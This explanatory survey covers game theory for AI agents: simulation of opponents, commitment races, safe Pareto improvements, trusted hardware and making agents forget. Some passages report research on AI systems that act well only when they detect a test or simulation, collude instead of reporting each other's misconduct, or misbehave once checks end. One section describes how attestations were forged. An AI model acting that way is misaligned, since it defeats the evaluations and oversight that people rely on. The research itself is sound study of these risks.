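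Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They define a generalized trust game as one where letting the target commit to a move first always leads to an outcome strictly better for both players than any equilibrium without commitment. If simulating the target lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount in such a game, there is an equilibrium with some simulation that both players strictly prefer to every equilibrium of the original game. The theorem's one technical condition is that whenever the simulator has several equally good replies, the target is indifferent between them.

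### When prediction hurts both, and when it cannot hurt the predictor

Two founders are considering a joint project that would give each a payoff of 100. The second founder would keep the profits in an account protected by a four-letter password. The first could try to steal the money, which would give her 200 if she guessed the password and −999 if she guessed wrong and went to jail. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so she wouldn't try, and the project goes ahead.

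If simulating her partner's choice of password took little compute, she would steal the money and leave him with −10. He expects this and refuses to start the project, so both lose 100. Both would be better off if simulation took too much compute to be practical.

Being able to predict its opponent can't make an agent worse off in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Kovařík and colleagues prove that at any simulation cost, the simulator gets at least as much in equilibrium as it would without simulation, and the target gets at most as much. The simulator can fall back on the strategy that guarantees its original payoff, and there is no joint gain for the target to withhold. Suppose the target picks a number from 1 to 10, and the simulator wins 1 for guessing it and loses 1 otherwise. The simulator averages −0.8 without simulation and 1 with free simulation.

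Some games go best when simulating the other agent takes some effort, but not a prohibitive amount. This can happen when either agent can walk away, the simulator would get a poor deal if it never simulated, and the agent being simulated would get a poor deal if the simulator always did. A moderate amount of effort then keeps both agents in the game.

### Opponents that randomize

These results assume that the simulator learns the target's exact move. That may not be possible if the target draws on a source of randomness outside its own code. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) models a simulator that learns only the probability of each move. If the target plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, knowing those probabilities doesn't help the simulator, whereas knowing the exact move would let it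 win every round.

This change can remove the benefit of simulation in a trust game. In the 2024 version, an honest investment program earns $20,000 each for the client and the program's owner, a dishonest one takes $100,000 from the client, and simulation costs the client $2,000. Once the client has paid for the simulation, she will trust any program that is honest at least 100/120 of the time, or about 83%, because she does no worse on average than by walking away. An owner who expects her to simulate therefore chooses that rate. This leaves the client with no expected gain to cover the $2,000, so she won't simulate, and without simulation she won't trust the owner.

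Kovařík and colleagues extend this result to every game where the target sees the simulator's move before acting, provided the target never picks a reply when another would be better for both players. In such games, this kind of simulation adds no equilibrium that is better for both than those they already had.

Simulation becomes useful again if the client has the option of trusting the program only partly. Suppose she has a safer arrangement that pays both sides $10,000 if the program is honest and lets a dishonest one take only $25,000. She will now trust the program fully only if it is honest at least 75/85 of the time, or about 88%. The owner earns more when she trusts it fully, so he has a reason not to go below that rate. In the resulting equilibrium, he submits a program that is honest 88% of the time, but 8% of the time he replaces it with one that is always dishonest. The client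 simulates 31% of the time and otherwise uses the safer arrangement. By these figures, she gains about $3,400 on average and he gains about $17,200.

Randomness also makes the joint project possible again, because the second founder can generate his password at random. However, it makes the small game with moves L and R worse for the simulator. If the simulator always simulates but sees only probabilities, the target can play L one-third of the time. U and D are then equally good for the simulator. If it breaks the tie by playing U, the target averages 2.33 and the simulator averages 0.67, compared with the 1 it would get with exact prediction.

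### How well can agents read each other?

Simulation has been hard to use in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analyzing opponents' code proved so fragile in a 2013 tournament for programs that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models may make this easier, since *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) finds that they can write programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it.

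A simulation is also reliable only if it runs the code the opponent will actually use and the simulated agent doesn't suspect that it is being simulated. The opponent could hand over fake code or change its code afterwards, and a capable agent might recognize that it is in a simulation and behave well only there. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that AI testers must allow for this possibility.

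When both agents can simulate, neither is simply the leader or the follower. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) considers agents that watch a simulation of their own encounter together, without knowing whether they are in a simulation themselves. This is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, with later rounds counting for less. Repetition can support cooperation, but also outcomes worse than any equilibrium of the original game. The paper predicts that the arrangement would usually help, since each player would have to opt in.

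Greater transparency may also help agents at other people's expense. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) varied how much programs could learn about each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where each player gains by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other. The paper treats this cooperation as a model of collusion, for instance between two AI systems that are supposed to report each other's misconduct.

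### When to give up prediction

An agent has a reason to give up prediction if it would get a higher payoff against an opponent that knows it can't predict than as a follower against an opponent that expects it to predict. The follower's payoff here is net of the resources it uses for simulation.

Whether an agent is worse off for predicting its opponent can depend on details that seem minor, such as whether two competing firms set quantities or prices. Suppose each firm chooses a quantity, and the market price is 1 minus the total. A firm that expects its rival to predict its output will produce more, so the rival produces less and earns less than it would without the prediction. Suppose instead that each firm chooses a price and sells 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's. A firm that expects its rival to predict its price will charge more, which benefits the rival by sending it extra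 customers. Consistent with this, *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) finds that a seller that perfectly predicts a rival's prices ends up as the follower and earns more for it.

The table applies the test to these cases, assuming that simulation is free and reveals the exact move.

| Situation | Payoff if known to be unable to predict | Payoff as follower | Give up prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
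| Game with moves L and R | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Joint project with a password | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| Firms choosing quantities | 0.111 | 0.063 | Yes |
| Firms choosing prices | 0.444 | 0.460 | No |
| Client and AI assistant | $0 | $25,000 | No |
| Guessing a number from 1 to 10 | −0.8 | 1 | No |

The test is harder to apply when either situation has several equilibria, because the agent must then judge which one the players will reach. Probably no shortcut works for every game. Both papers on simulation prove that, under standard assumptions, deciding whether simulation improves the outcome for the players is computationally intractable in general. The 2023 paper gives a fast method for games in which no two payoffs are equal, if simulation is exact and takes few resources.

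### Showing that an agent does not predict

Giving up prediction helps only if it is binding as well as public, as with refusing the agency's report. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, show this with an AI adviser that knows a fact its user doesn't. Without an adviser, the user's payoff is 3. With an adviser that is eager to help, the user's opponent expects an informed user and changes its move, which lowers the payoff to 2. The adviser could restore the 3 by binding itself in advance to say nothing useful. Staying silent without that commitment wouldn't work, because the adviser would want to speak once the opponent went back to its original move. An agent that can still run its simulator has the same problem.

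Refusing to accept the opponent's code is more convincing, much like being Schelling's bargainer who cannot receive mail. The agent may have to keep refusing, because an opponent that gains by moving first will want the agent to read its code and may even pay it to do so. But the agent can also predict without the code, by questioning a publicly available model or asking another model to act as the opponent.

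Letting the opponent test the agent wouldn't settle the matter either. An opponent who sees only a program's answers to a set of test inputs can't rule out that it behaves differently on every other input, as Duclaux and colleagues point out. The tests are useful only if the program can't distinguish them from the real encounter.

The agent only has to show that its own move won't change if its opponent's does, not that it has no idea what the opponent will do. A platform that runs both agents could ensure this by withholding anything that would reveal a change in either one's behavior. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what its program does without the other noticing, the only stable outcomes without randomizing are those of the original game. Withholding this information would protect the simulator in the game with moves L and R, but it would also prevent the client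 from checking her AI assistant.

Without such a platform, the agent could publish a program that takes no information about its opponent as input. The opponent would still need proof that the agent is running this program, which may require special hardware. Publishing a program with a fixed move also makes the agent a leader, and if both sides try to lead, they may commit to incompatible moves.

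## Does committing before learning lead to worse conflicts?

An agent can gain by committing to a move regardless of what its opponent does, but only if the opponent doesn't do the same. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this incentive could push advanced AI systems to commit before they know enough to do it well.

### The race to commit first

The argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their situation came about. If a rival makes a credible threat, such an agent gives in whenever resisting would be worse for it. It also makes threats whenever it expects others to give in. Each agent therefore wants its rivals to learn of its commitments before it learns of theirs. Concern for reputation usually limits this behavior, since someone who gives in to one bully may attract others, but it may not be enough if the stakes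 are high or the agents will meet only once.

An agent can come first without acting earlier. If it makes a binding demand in March without knowing that its rival made one in January, the rival's demand has not influenced it. An agent can also learn about a rival by predicting what the rival would do, so even careful thought may put the agent at a disadvantage.

The game of Chicken shows both the temptation and the danger of committing before learning. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. If both swerve, each gets 2. If only one swerves, the one who dares gets 4 and the other gets 0. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10.

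Now suppose each driver is an AI agent with two options. It can look, which means finding out whether the other has committed and then making its best reply, or it can refuse to look and commit to daring. If both look, they toss a coin to decide who swerves, and each averages 2.

| | B looks | B refuses to look and dares |
|---|---|---|
| A looks | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| A refuses to look and dares | 4, 0 | −10, −10 |

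Refusing to look raises A's payoff from 2 to 4 if B looks, but it ruins both if B refuses too. If B refuses with probability *q*, A expects 4(1 − *q*) − 10*q* from refusing and 2(1 − *q*) from looking, so refusing is better for A if *q* is less than one-sixth.

In some equilibria only one agent refuses, but each would like to be that one. In the equilibrium where both randomize, each refuses one time in six, so both refuse one time in 36. Each averages 1.67, compared with 2 if neither could refuse. This loss is modest because players in equilibrium judge each other's behavior correctly. Agents that misjudge each other can do much worse. If each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will refuse, each expects 2.6 from refusing and 1.8 from looking, so both refuse and get −10. An agent that hurries to commit before studying its rival is especially likely to misjudge it.

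### Two standards of fairness

Agents can make incompatible demands without being greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish anyone who tries to bully them. One considers any demand for more than its Nash bargaining solution share to be bullying, where the Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

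The two standards can clash. Suppose A and B must share 10 units of computing power, and neither gets any without a deal. A could use all 10 units, but B could use only 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of what it could use, which is 6.67 for A and 3.33 for B. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to 11.67, more than the 10 available. Both would have done better under either standard than in a war, but they chose their standards before they met.

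One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that people find it hard to bind themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she had no way to make the threat binding. An AI might be able to bind itself just by changing its code. It might also be harder to retaliate against, which would give it less reason to hold back. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on preventing them.

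### Why an updateless agent can afford to look

In the table above, an agent refuses to look because it would swerve if it saw its rival daring. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning what it now knows, so it can still dare after seeing that its rival is daring.

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) illustrates this with a driver called Alice, whose opponent moves first but can perfectly predict her response. With the payoffs used here, if Alice would swerve on seeing the opponent dare, the opponent dares and she gets 0. If she would dare regardless, the opponent swerves and she gets 4. Alice sees the opponent's move in both cases, but she gets 4 in the second because nothing she sees will change what she does.

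Ignorance therefore substitutes for a commitment that an agent can't otherwise make. In the procurement game, the small company had to refuse the agency's report because nobody would have believed a promise to disregard it. An updateless company could read the report, decline to invest anyway, and still get 2, as long as its rival knew that it was updateless. It could also use what it had read in other dealings where knowledge does no harm.

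In a comment on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly writes that an updateless agent should "never need to remain ignorant of anything."

### Deciding which facts to act on

Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn freely, but it must still decide which facts its actions should depend on. An agent whose move depends on its rival's can avoid a crash, but the rival can exploit this dependence, while an agent that ignores its rival's move may crash. Soto argues that no rule can settle this for every agent, because the best policy depends on what the agent believed about its rivals at the start. Agents that start with different beliefs may choose policies that clash.

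Updatelessness also gives no protection from conflict when both sides are updateless. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that two updateless agents that disregard each other's demands are in effect choosing at the same time. If each initially thought there was a 10% chance that the other would insist on daring, both will dare, even if they see the crash coming.

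An agent's initial beliefs may also be incomplete. Suppose some of Alice's opponents are stubborn and dare no matter what she does, while the rest predict her response as before. Her payoffs are then as follows.

| Alice's policy | Opponent that predicts her response | Stubborn opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always dares | 4 | −10 |
| Swerves if she sees the opponent dare | 0 | 0 |

If a fraction *p* of opponents are stubborn, she gets 4 − 14*p* on average by always daring. This is the better policy only if *p* is below about 29%.

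Suppose that Alice adopts a policy of always daring without having thought of stubborn opponents, and then sees her opponent dare. Macé and colleagues compare two ways she could react. A closed-minded agent keeps to its policy and crashes. An open-minded agent works out what probability it should have initially assigned to stubborn opponents and switches to the policy that would have been best given that probability, so Alice swerves if the probability is 40%.

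But an opponent that can predict her may foresee this and dare in order to make her think of stubborn opponents, and she will get 0 instead of 4. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both do what its improved beliefs recommend and avoid being exploited this way. They prefer the open-minded agent despite this weakness, but that agent can still crash. If Alice decides that she should have put the chance of a stubborn opponent at 10%, she will keep daring, even though her opponent may well be stubborn.

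### Commitments that can be taken back

Agents can end up with incompatible commitments because checking what the other has committed to takes time. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group, gives an example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, and neither can verify what the other has done until after both successors are bound.

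A "boomerang" protocol would let agents reconsider their commitments before they take effect. Agents would register each commitment on a shared platform that records the time, and it would become binding only after a fixed period. Before then, the agent would have to submit a sealed decision to keep or revoke it. Only the agent that registered later could make its decision depend on the other's.

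For example, suppose A registers a commitment to dare, and B does the same a moment later, before seeing A's. Both discover the clash during the waiting period. B can then submit the decision "revoke if A keeps its commitment." If A keeps it, A gets 4 and B gets 0, instead of −10 each.

The protocol works only if agents can't bind themselves anywhere else and can't credibly reveal their sealed decisions early. Otherwise they would race to do one or the other. Under the protocol, agents would still race to register first, but losing that race would do them much less harm than a crash.

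A harder problem is that B may not want to revoke its commitment, even if it can. The Center points out that if an agent will revoke its demand whenever it clashes with a rival's, rivals can exploit this by demanding more. B may therefore keep its commitment whatever A does, hoping that A will expect this and back down.

### Revealing secrets on agreed terms

A conflict can happen because one side can't safely prove a fact that would prevent it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that offers to split a territory with a neighbor without knowing whether the neighbor's army is strong or weak. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point in the neighbor's defenses that the first country could attack.

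Suppose, with invented numbers, that the territory is worth 1 and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. The neighbor has a 25% chance of being strong. A strong neighbor would win a war 80% of the time and a weak one 30%, so a strong neighbor expects 0.7 from fighting and a weak one expects 0.2. The first country does best to offer 0.2, which a weak neighbor accepts and a strong one rejects.

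War therefore breaks out a quarter of the time. When it does, the first country can expect 0.1 and the neighbor 0.7, so both would prefer a peaceful split of 0.2 and 0.8. But if the neighbor would lose 0.3 from an attack on the weak point, it won't let the inspectors in.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is for the neighbor to commit to a program that reveals its secrets only if the other country's program is already committed to the agreed split and to not attacking the weak point. Here, committing before learning prevents a war, because the other country gives up its freedom to attack before it finds out where to strike. They prove that commitments of this kind can support any efficient outcome, as long as each side does at least as well as it would if the others set out to punish it. An outcome is efficient if no change could make one side better off without making another worse off.

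The agents must be able to verify each other's commitments and prove the facts they disclose. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time were transparent enough for this. The agents must also agree on which outcome to aim for. The two AIs with different standards of fairness could know everything about each other's needs and still disagree about who should get what, so disclosure would not have helped them.

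### Making a clash less costly

Agents that can't agree on a fair split may still agree that a clash should do less damage. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two sides that are about to fight over territory. They could avoid the damage of fighting by holding a lottery instead, with each side's chance of getting the territory equal to its chance of winning the war.

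For a less harmful conflict to benefit the agents, they have to go on bargaining as if it were just as harmful as before. Suppose the loss from a crash in the game of Chicken falls from 10 to 1. If each agent still refuses to look one time in six, its average payoff rises from 1.67 to 1.92. But an agent now does better by refusing whenever the other's chance of refusing is below two-thirds. In the new mixed-strategy equilibrium, each agent refuses two times in three and averages only 0.67, so both are worse off than they were when the loss was 10.

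One way to avoid this is to rescale and shift all the payoffs. In an example from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), two players replace their game with a substitute in which each payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5, so 0 becomes 2.5 and 4 becomes 4.5. Every outcome is better for both players, but which moves are better than others stays the same. The paper therefore assumes that the players would play the substitute as they would have played the original. It finds that if outsiders are willing to bet with the players, such substitutes exist for almost any game in which the players' payoffs don't always add up to the same total.

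Agents could also adopt surrogate goals, a method in the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda. An agent comes to care about something it didn't value before, so that rivals can threaten that instead of something whose loss would do real harm. If the agent gives in to the new threats exactly as often as it would have to the old ones, rivals have almost no reason to change their demands, and any threat they carry out does less damage.

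DiGiovanni and colleagues study a method based on renegotiation. Two AI assistants are trying to schedule a meeting, with the following payoffs.

| Outcome | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

If the first assistant insists on slot 1 and the second on slot 2, they don't meet and both get 0. A renegotiation program first works out what the two assistants would do by default. If those defaults clash and both programs propose the same improvement, such as slot 3, the assistants adopt it. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

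Accepting slot 3 doesn't weaken an assistant's position. The other assistant gets 1, the same as if it had given way at the start, so it gains nothing by holding out for renegotiation. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, agents always have reason to renegotiate at least this far. Each agent is then guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, which is 1 in the scheduling game and 0 instead of −10 in Chicken. The result doesn't guarantee anything better, so the assistants may still fail to meet in slot 1 or slot 2.

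This works only if agents can read each other's programs and are confident that nobody will treat them worse for being willing to renegotiate. The Center is unsure how far these assumptions hold. Agents that expect conflict to do less harm may raise their original demands, as in the game with the milder crash, so a rival may take part in renegotiation only if it can tell that they haven't.

The Center thinks surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. Even a sensible safety rule could prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. For example, developers might forbid the AI to change its goals without human approval, and a war between AIs might then kill everyone who could give that approval. The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that they or their developers will rule them out by mistake.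 It has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements.

### Would smarter agents avoid the problem?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that superintelligent agents could easily deal with commitment races because they would be under little time pressure. An agent has to settle its own commitment before it examines anyone else's, but it can think for as long as it likes before doing either.

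In the post's main example, two agents each demand 51% of a pie without looking at the other's demand. Each then destroys part of the other's share, an amount that depends on how much the demands overlap and how much it has lost. Both end up with 47%, so they lose little from a small misjudgment. But under the same rule, demands of 60% would leave each agent with 20%, and demands of two-thirds would leave both with nothing.

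The post's author later found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could do better by making an exception for any rival that had committed without knowing about the exception. This would avoid a damaging fight without having encouraged the rival's demand. But if agents make such exceptions, stubborn commitments become advantageous again.

A different proposal is to make a fair demand and refuse unfair ones just often enough to make them unprofitable. In the dispute over computing power, B thinks A is entitled to 5 units, so it accepts A's demand for 6.67 slightly less than 75% of the time. A then gets slightly less than 5 on average and gains nothing by exaggerating what it considers fair. The two still usually reach a deal, even though they disagree about what is fair.

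DiGiovanni objects that this works only if nearly everyone adopts the same policy or chooses their demands in response to it. A rival may ignore the policy to avoid being exploited, just as the agent ignores the rival's demands. If A has already committed to demanding 9 units, B's policy makes the talks fail at least 44% of the time without changing A's demand.

Greater intelligence may not be enough to solve this. Soto compares the problem to the board game Go, where making a program more capable helps it beat a person but not a copy of itself. Smarter agents will get better at cooperating, but also at exploiting each other. They may also have to make important commitments long before they are superintelligent.

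DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more rivals would accept a fair demand than an unfair one. But he doesn't think anyone can be confident of this, since some AIs may have values or beliefs that make risking conflict look worthwhile.

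## Can an AI agent prove that it does not know something?

A shop that forgets its customers earns more only if they believe it has forgotten, and a buyer who limits what she learns gets a low price only if the seller can tell that she learned nothing else. People can rarely prove such things. An AI agent might be able to, because outsiders can examine the program it runs and the data it stores.

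Depending on the situation, the agent may have to prove that it never received a fact, as the small company did with the agency's report, or that it has erased one, as the shop did with its sales records. It may also have to prove that it can't infer the fact from something else. For example, a shop that deletes yesterday's sales records but counts its remaining stock can still work out whether its only customer bought anything.

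### What sealed hardware can show

Most proposals rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that runs a known program in isolation and can prove to outsiders which program it is. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the machine's operator never holds. *Conditional Recall* cites a test in which this protection slowed language models on Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7%. On the newer Blackwell chips, the protection covers a model's weights, prompts, output and working memory, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

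Engineers call the proof remote attestation. As *πCreds* (2026) explains, the manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each device. The device takes a fingerprint of the code it has loaded and signs the program's output together with that fingerprint. Anyone can then check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the program they expect.

Suppose the small company in the procurement game lets an agent in a TEE make its investment decision. The agent's program accepts the auction rules and rejects every other document. The large company can read the code, check the fingerprint and conclude that this agent has not received the report. The same check shows that an agent no longer has a document if its code deletes the document after use and never sends it anywhere. But the document must have been inside the TEE from the start, since the program can't delete a copy that someone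 made earlier.

The proof covers only one running program. The company's managers could read the report themselves and tell the agent to invest in solution E. The large company therefore also needs to know that the managers can't overrule the agent or send it instructions that reveal the answer.

Checking the fingerprint of a language model's weights identifies the model but doesn't show which facts it learned in training. An agent that can read the web raises a similar problem. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that trusted hardware can guarantee which website a program's data came from, but not that the data is correct. It also can't guarantee that an approved website won't contain the fact the agent is supposed to lack.

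Many agents send each request to an AI company instead of running their own model, and the company's servers may keep a log. *VET Your Agent* (2025) concludes that TEEs suit agents that run an open model locally. Covering the other agents would require the AI company to change its own systems, which the paper describes as infeasible for most large services.

### Forging the proof

Secrets can leak from a TEE even if nobody breaks its encryption. Researchers have recovered protected data by timing accesses to a processor's cache or watching which parts of memory a program uses. An attacker who exploits one of these side channels gets a copy that the program can't delete.

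A forged attestation is worse, because it lets an agent that knows a fact pass for one that doesn't. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed that a hobbyist could forge one. They built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. These servers use deterministic encryption, so the same data always produces the same encrypted text. The researchers matched repeated patterns to recover a key that Intel's attestation depends on. They could then sign false attestations for programs running with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting an attestation from a different computer.

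Their attack requires physical access to the machine. Intel and AMD treat such attacks as outside the scope of their designs, and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD confirmed it plans no fix. This may be reasonable for a cloud customer whose data sits in a guarded building, but it is a serious weakness for proving ignorance, because the agent's owner has a reason to cheat and may also own the machine. The other side should probably insist on a machine in a third party's data center. According to Chuang and colleagues, some operators are starting to check a processor's location or to accept only processors on a list of those known to be in secure places.

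Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind attestation on AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP protection. A machine with outdated, vulnerable firmware can then pass as fully updated.

### Erasing a fact from an agent

Even on secure hardware, the program has to delete every trace of a fact, and an agent built on a language model leaves many. It writes summaries and plans based on what it has read. It also stores intermediate calculations in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation at each step.

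In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of making an agent forget a fact, mainly with a small Llama model. They first checked whether the fact turned up when the agent did an ordinary task. They then tried to draw it out with six prompts, and in one of these they asked the agent what it had been told to forget.

Another test measured whether a withdrawn request still influenced the agent's choices. A user asked the agent to avoid one of two very similar providers and later withdrew the request. The agent then had to choose between them. An agent that had never seen the request avoided that provider 32% of the time, so a rate above 32% means the request still had an effect.

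| Method | Fact leaked in ordinary tasks | Fact leaked to at least one of six prompts | Agent avoided the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete the stored memory record | 86–100% | Not reported | 100% |
| Tell the agent to forget | 0–72% | 100% | 100% |
| Remove the original message but keep summaries and plans | 39–94% | 73–97% | 80% |
| Go back and replay without the fact | 0% | 0% | 32% |
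| Restart without the fact | 0% | 0% | 32% |

Deleting the memory record, which is what most current products do, made no difference. Telling the agent to forget made it more discreet, but it still acted on the fact. The agents in the provider test never mentioned the withdrawn request, so a keyword search of their output would have found nothing.

The successful method restores the agent's state from just before the fact arrived, then reprocesses the rest of the conversation with the fact removed. If a conversation has *T* steps and the fact arrives at step *τ*, the agent must repeat *T* − *τ* + 1 steps, or 11 if the fact arrives at step 90 of 100. Yao and colleagues prove that no exact method can always repeat fewer. They also tried removing only the part of the cache that held the fact, but the fact still leaked in up to 93% of cases because the model had already used it to calculate later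 entries.

An attested program could carry out this replay and give the other side evidence of the erasure. But replay works less well in negotiations, because it feeds the agent the same later messages even though the other side might have written different ones if the agent had never known the fact. For example, if a seller cut her price after a well-informed question, the lower price stays in the record and hints at what the agent knew. Discarding the whole session avoids this problem, but neither method removes what a model learned in training.

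### Losing track of time

Sometimes an agent gains by forgetting how far an interaction has gone. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an investment bot, Bobble, that offers a customer, Alice, a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, Alice finds out and leaves. If Bobble behaves, it gets access to her money and can then invest or steal it.

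With invented numbers, suppose Bobble gets 60 for investing honestly, 100 for stealing and 0 if it cheats during the trial. A bot that remembers the trial will behave until it is over and then steal. Alice expects this and never signs up, so Bobble gets nothing. Now suppose Bobble can't tell whether the trial is over. It then has to behave well with the same probability *x* both times, and it expects

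100*x*(1 − *x*) + 60*x*² = 100*x* − 40*x*².

The best choice is *x* = 1. Bobble then always invests honestly, so Alice can trust it, and Bobble gets 60. If honest investing paid less than half as much as stealing, Bobble would sometimes steal.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to safety tests, which work better if an AI can't tell a test from real use or remember having taken one. But forgetting doesn't guarantee good behavior. Suppose an AI gets a payoff of 10 for misbehaving in real use, 1 for behaving well, and nothing if it misbehaves in either of two earlier tests. If it can't tell the tests from real use, it does best by behaving well about 74% of the time.

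Schlegel and Sun describe forgetting as taking a pill. The person taking it chooses what to forget, can't recover it later, and remembers having taken the pill. The other players see them take it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) running a program that deletes data would play the same role for an AI agent.

In one of their examples, a buyer and a carpet vendor haggle over a rug worth $12,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the vendor. The buyer offers $4,000 and the vendor asks for $10,000. Each believes that with probability *π* the other is stubborn and will never change price. A reasonable player therefore pretends to be stubborn too and waits for the other to give in. Whoever gives in gains $2,000, and the other gains $8,000.

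Delay makes a deal less valuable. If its value shrinks at rate *β*, a buyer who waits instead of giving in loses 2,000*β* per unit of time, but he gains an extra $6,000 if the vendor gives in first. The two balance when the vendor gives in at rate *β*/3, and the same is true the other way around. The probability that a given player gives in before time *t* is therefore

*F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*βt*/3),

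up to time *T* = −3 ln(*π*)/*β*, when only stubborn players are left. If the value shrinks by 3% a minute and *π* is 10%, the talks can last almost four hours. A reasonable player expects to gain only $2,000, the same as from giving in immediately, although the two have $10,000 to share.

Now suppose the buyer takes the pill in front of the vendor and keeps forgetting how long the talks have lasted. Schlegel and Sun construct an equilibrium in which he always offers $4,000 and a reasonable vendor accepts, since waiting will not bring a higher offer. The buyer gains $8,000 unless the vendor really is stubborn.

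This requires that only the buyer has the pill and that the vendor sees him take it. The buyer must also remember the rules and the payoffs but have no other way to tell the time.

Even then, the outcome depends on what the players expect of each other. If the buyer thought the vendor would never compromise, he would do best to pay $10,000 at once, and a vendor who knew this would hold out. The pill erases the buyer's memory of the talks, but he still knows they aren't over. He might infer that this vendor is probably stubborn, since a reasonable one would have accepted by now, and decide to give in without knowing the time.

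Some kinds of forgetting help only if a whole group forgets. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, the mafia kills business owners who offer too little protection money, so that later victims will pay more. If only one owner forgets the earlier murders, that owner gains nothing, because the mafia still wants to frighten the others. If all the owners publicly forget together, there is an equilibrium in which they offer little and the mafia accepts. But the local newspaper reported the murders, so the owners would also have to avoid its archive.

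Forgetting can make an agent's work harder too. Tewolde and colleagues describe a medical AI that looks for blood donors and must forget everyone it finds unsuitable, because people might otherwise not share their medical history. The AI may then waste time on the same unsuitable person twice. Finding the best plan for an agent that forgets is computationally intractable in general. A commercial solver finished only 28% of the 61 test problems in the paper, although faster methods often found good plans.

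### Showing an idea without giving it away

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described a problem with selling information. Buyers want to inspect it before they pay, but once they have inspected it, they have it. An inventor may therefore keep an idea secret, and an investor won't pay for it without seeing it. A non-disclosure agreement helps only if the inventor can detect misuse and prove it in court.

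In *NDAI*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose letting two AI agents, one for an inventor and one for an investor, negotiate inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Let *v* be the value of the inventor's idea if the investor backs it. Without the investor, the inventor could earn a fraction *a* of that value. If the inventor discloses a part worth *d* and the investor pays a price *P*, the inventor gets *P* + *a*(*v* − *d*) and the investor gets *d* − *P*. If the investor takes the disclosed part without paying, the inventor gets only *a*(*v* − *d*) and the investor gets *d*. The investor always does better by not paying, so in ordinary talks the inventor discloses nothing and gets *av*, while the investor gets 0.

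The proposed arrangement works as follows:

1. The inventor and the investor each decide whether to use the TEE. If either refuses, they are back in ordinary talks.
2. The investor gives its agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives the other agent the idea.
3. Inside the TEE, the inventor's agent shows the idea to the investor's agent, and they bargain over the price.
4. Each agent accepts the deal or exits.
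5. If both accept, the program releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either exits, the program deletes the session.

The agents split the value using the Nash bargaining solution, which here means sharing the gain from the deal equally. Without a deal, the inventor would get *ad* from the part disclosed to the agent and the investor would get nothing. The inventor's share is therefore (1 + *a*)/2 and the investor's is (1 − *a*)/2.

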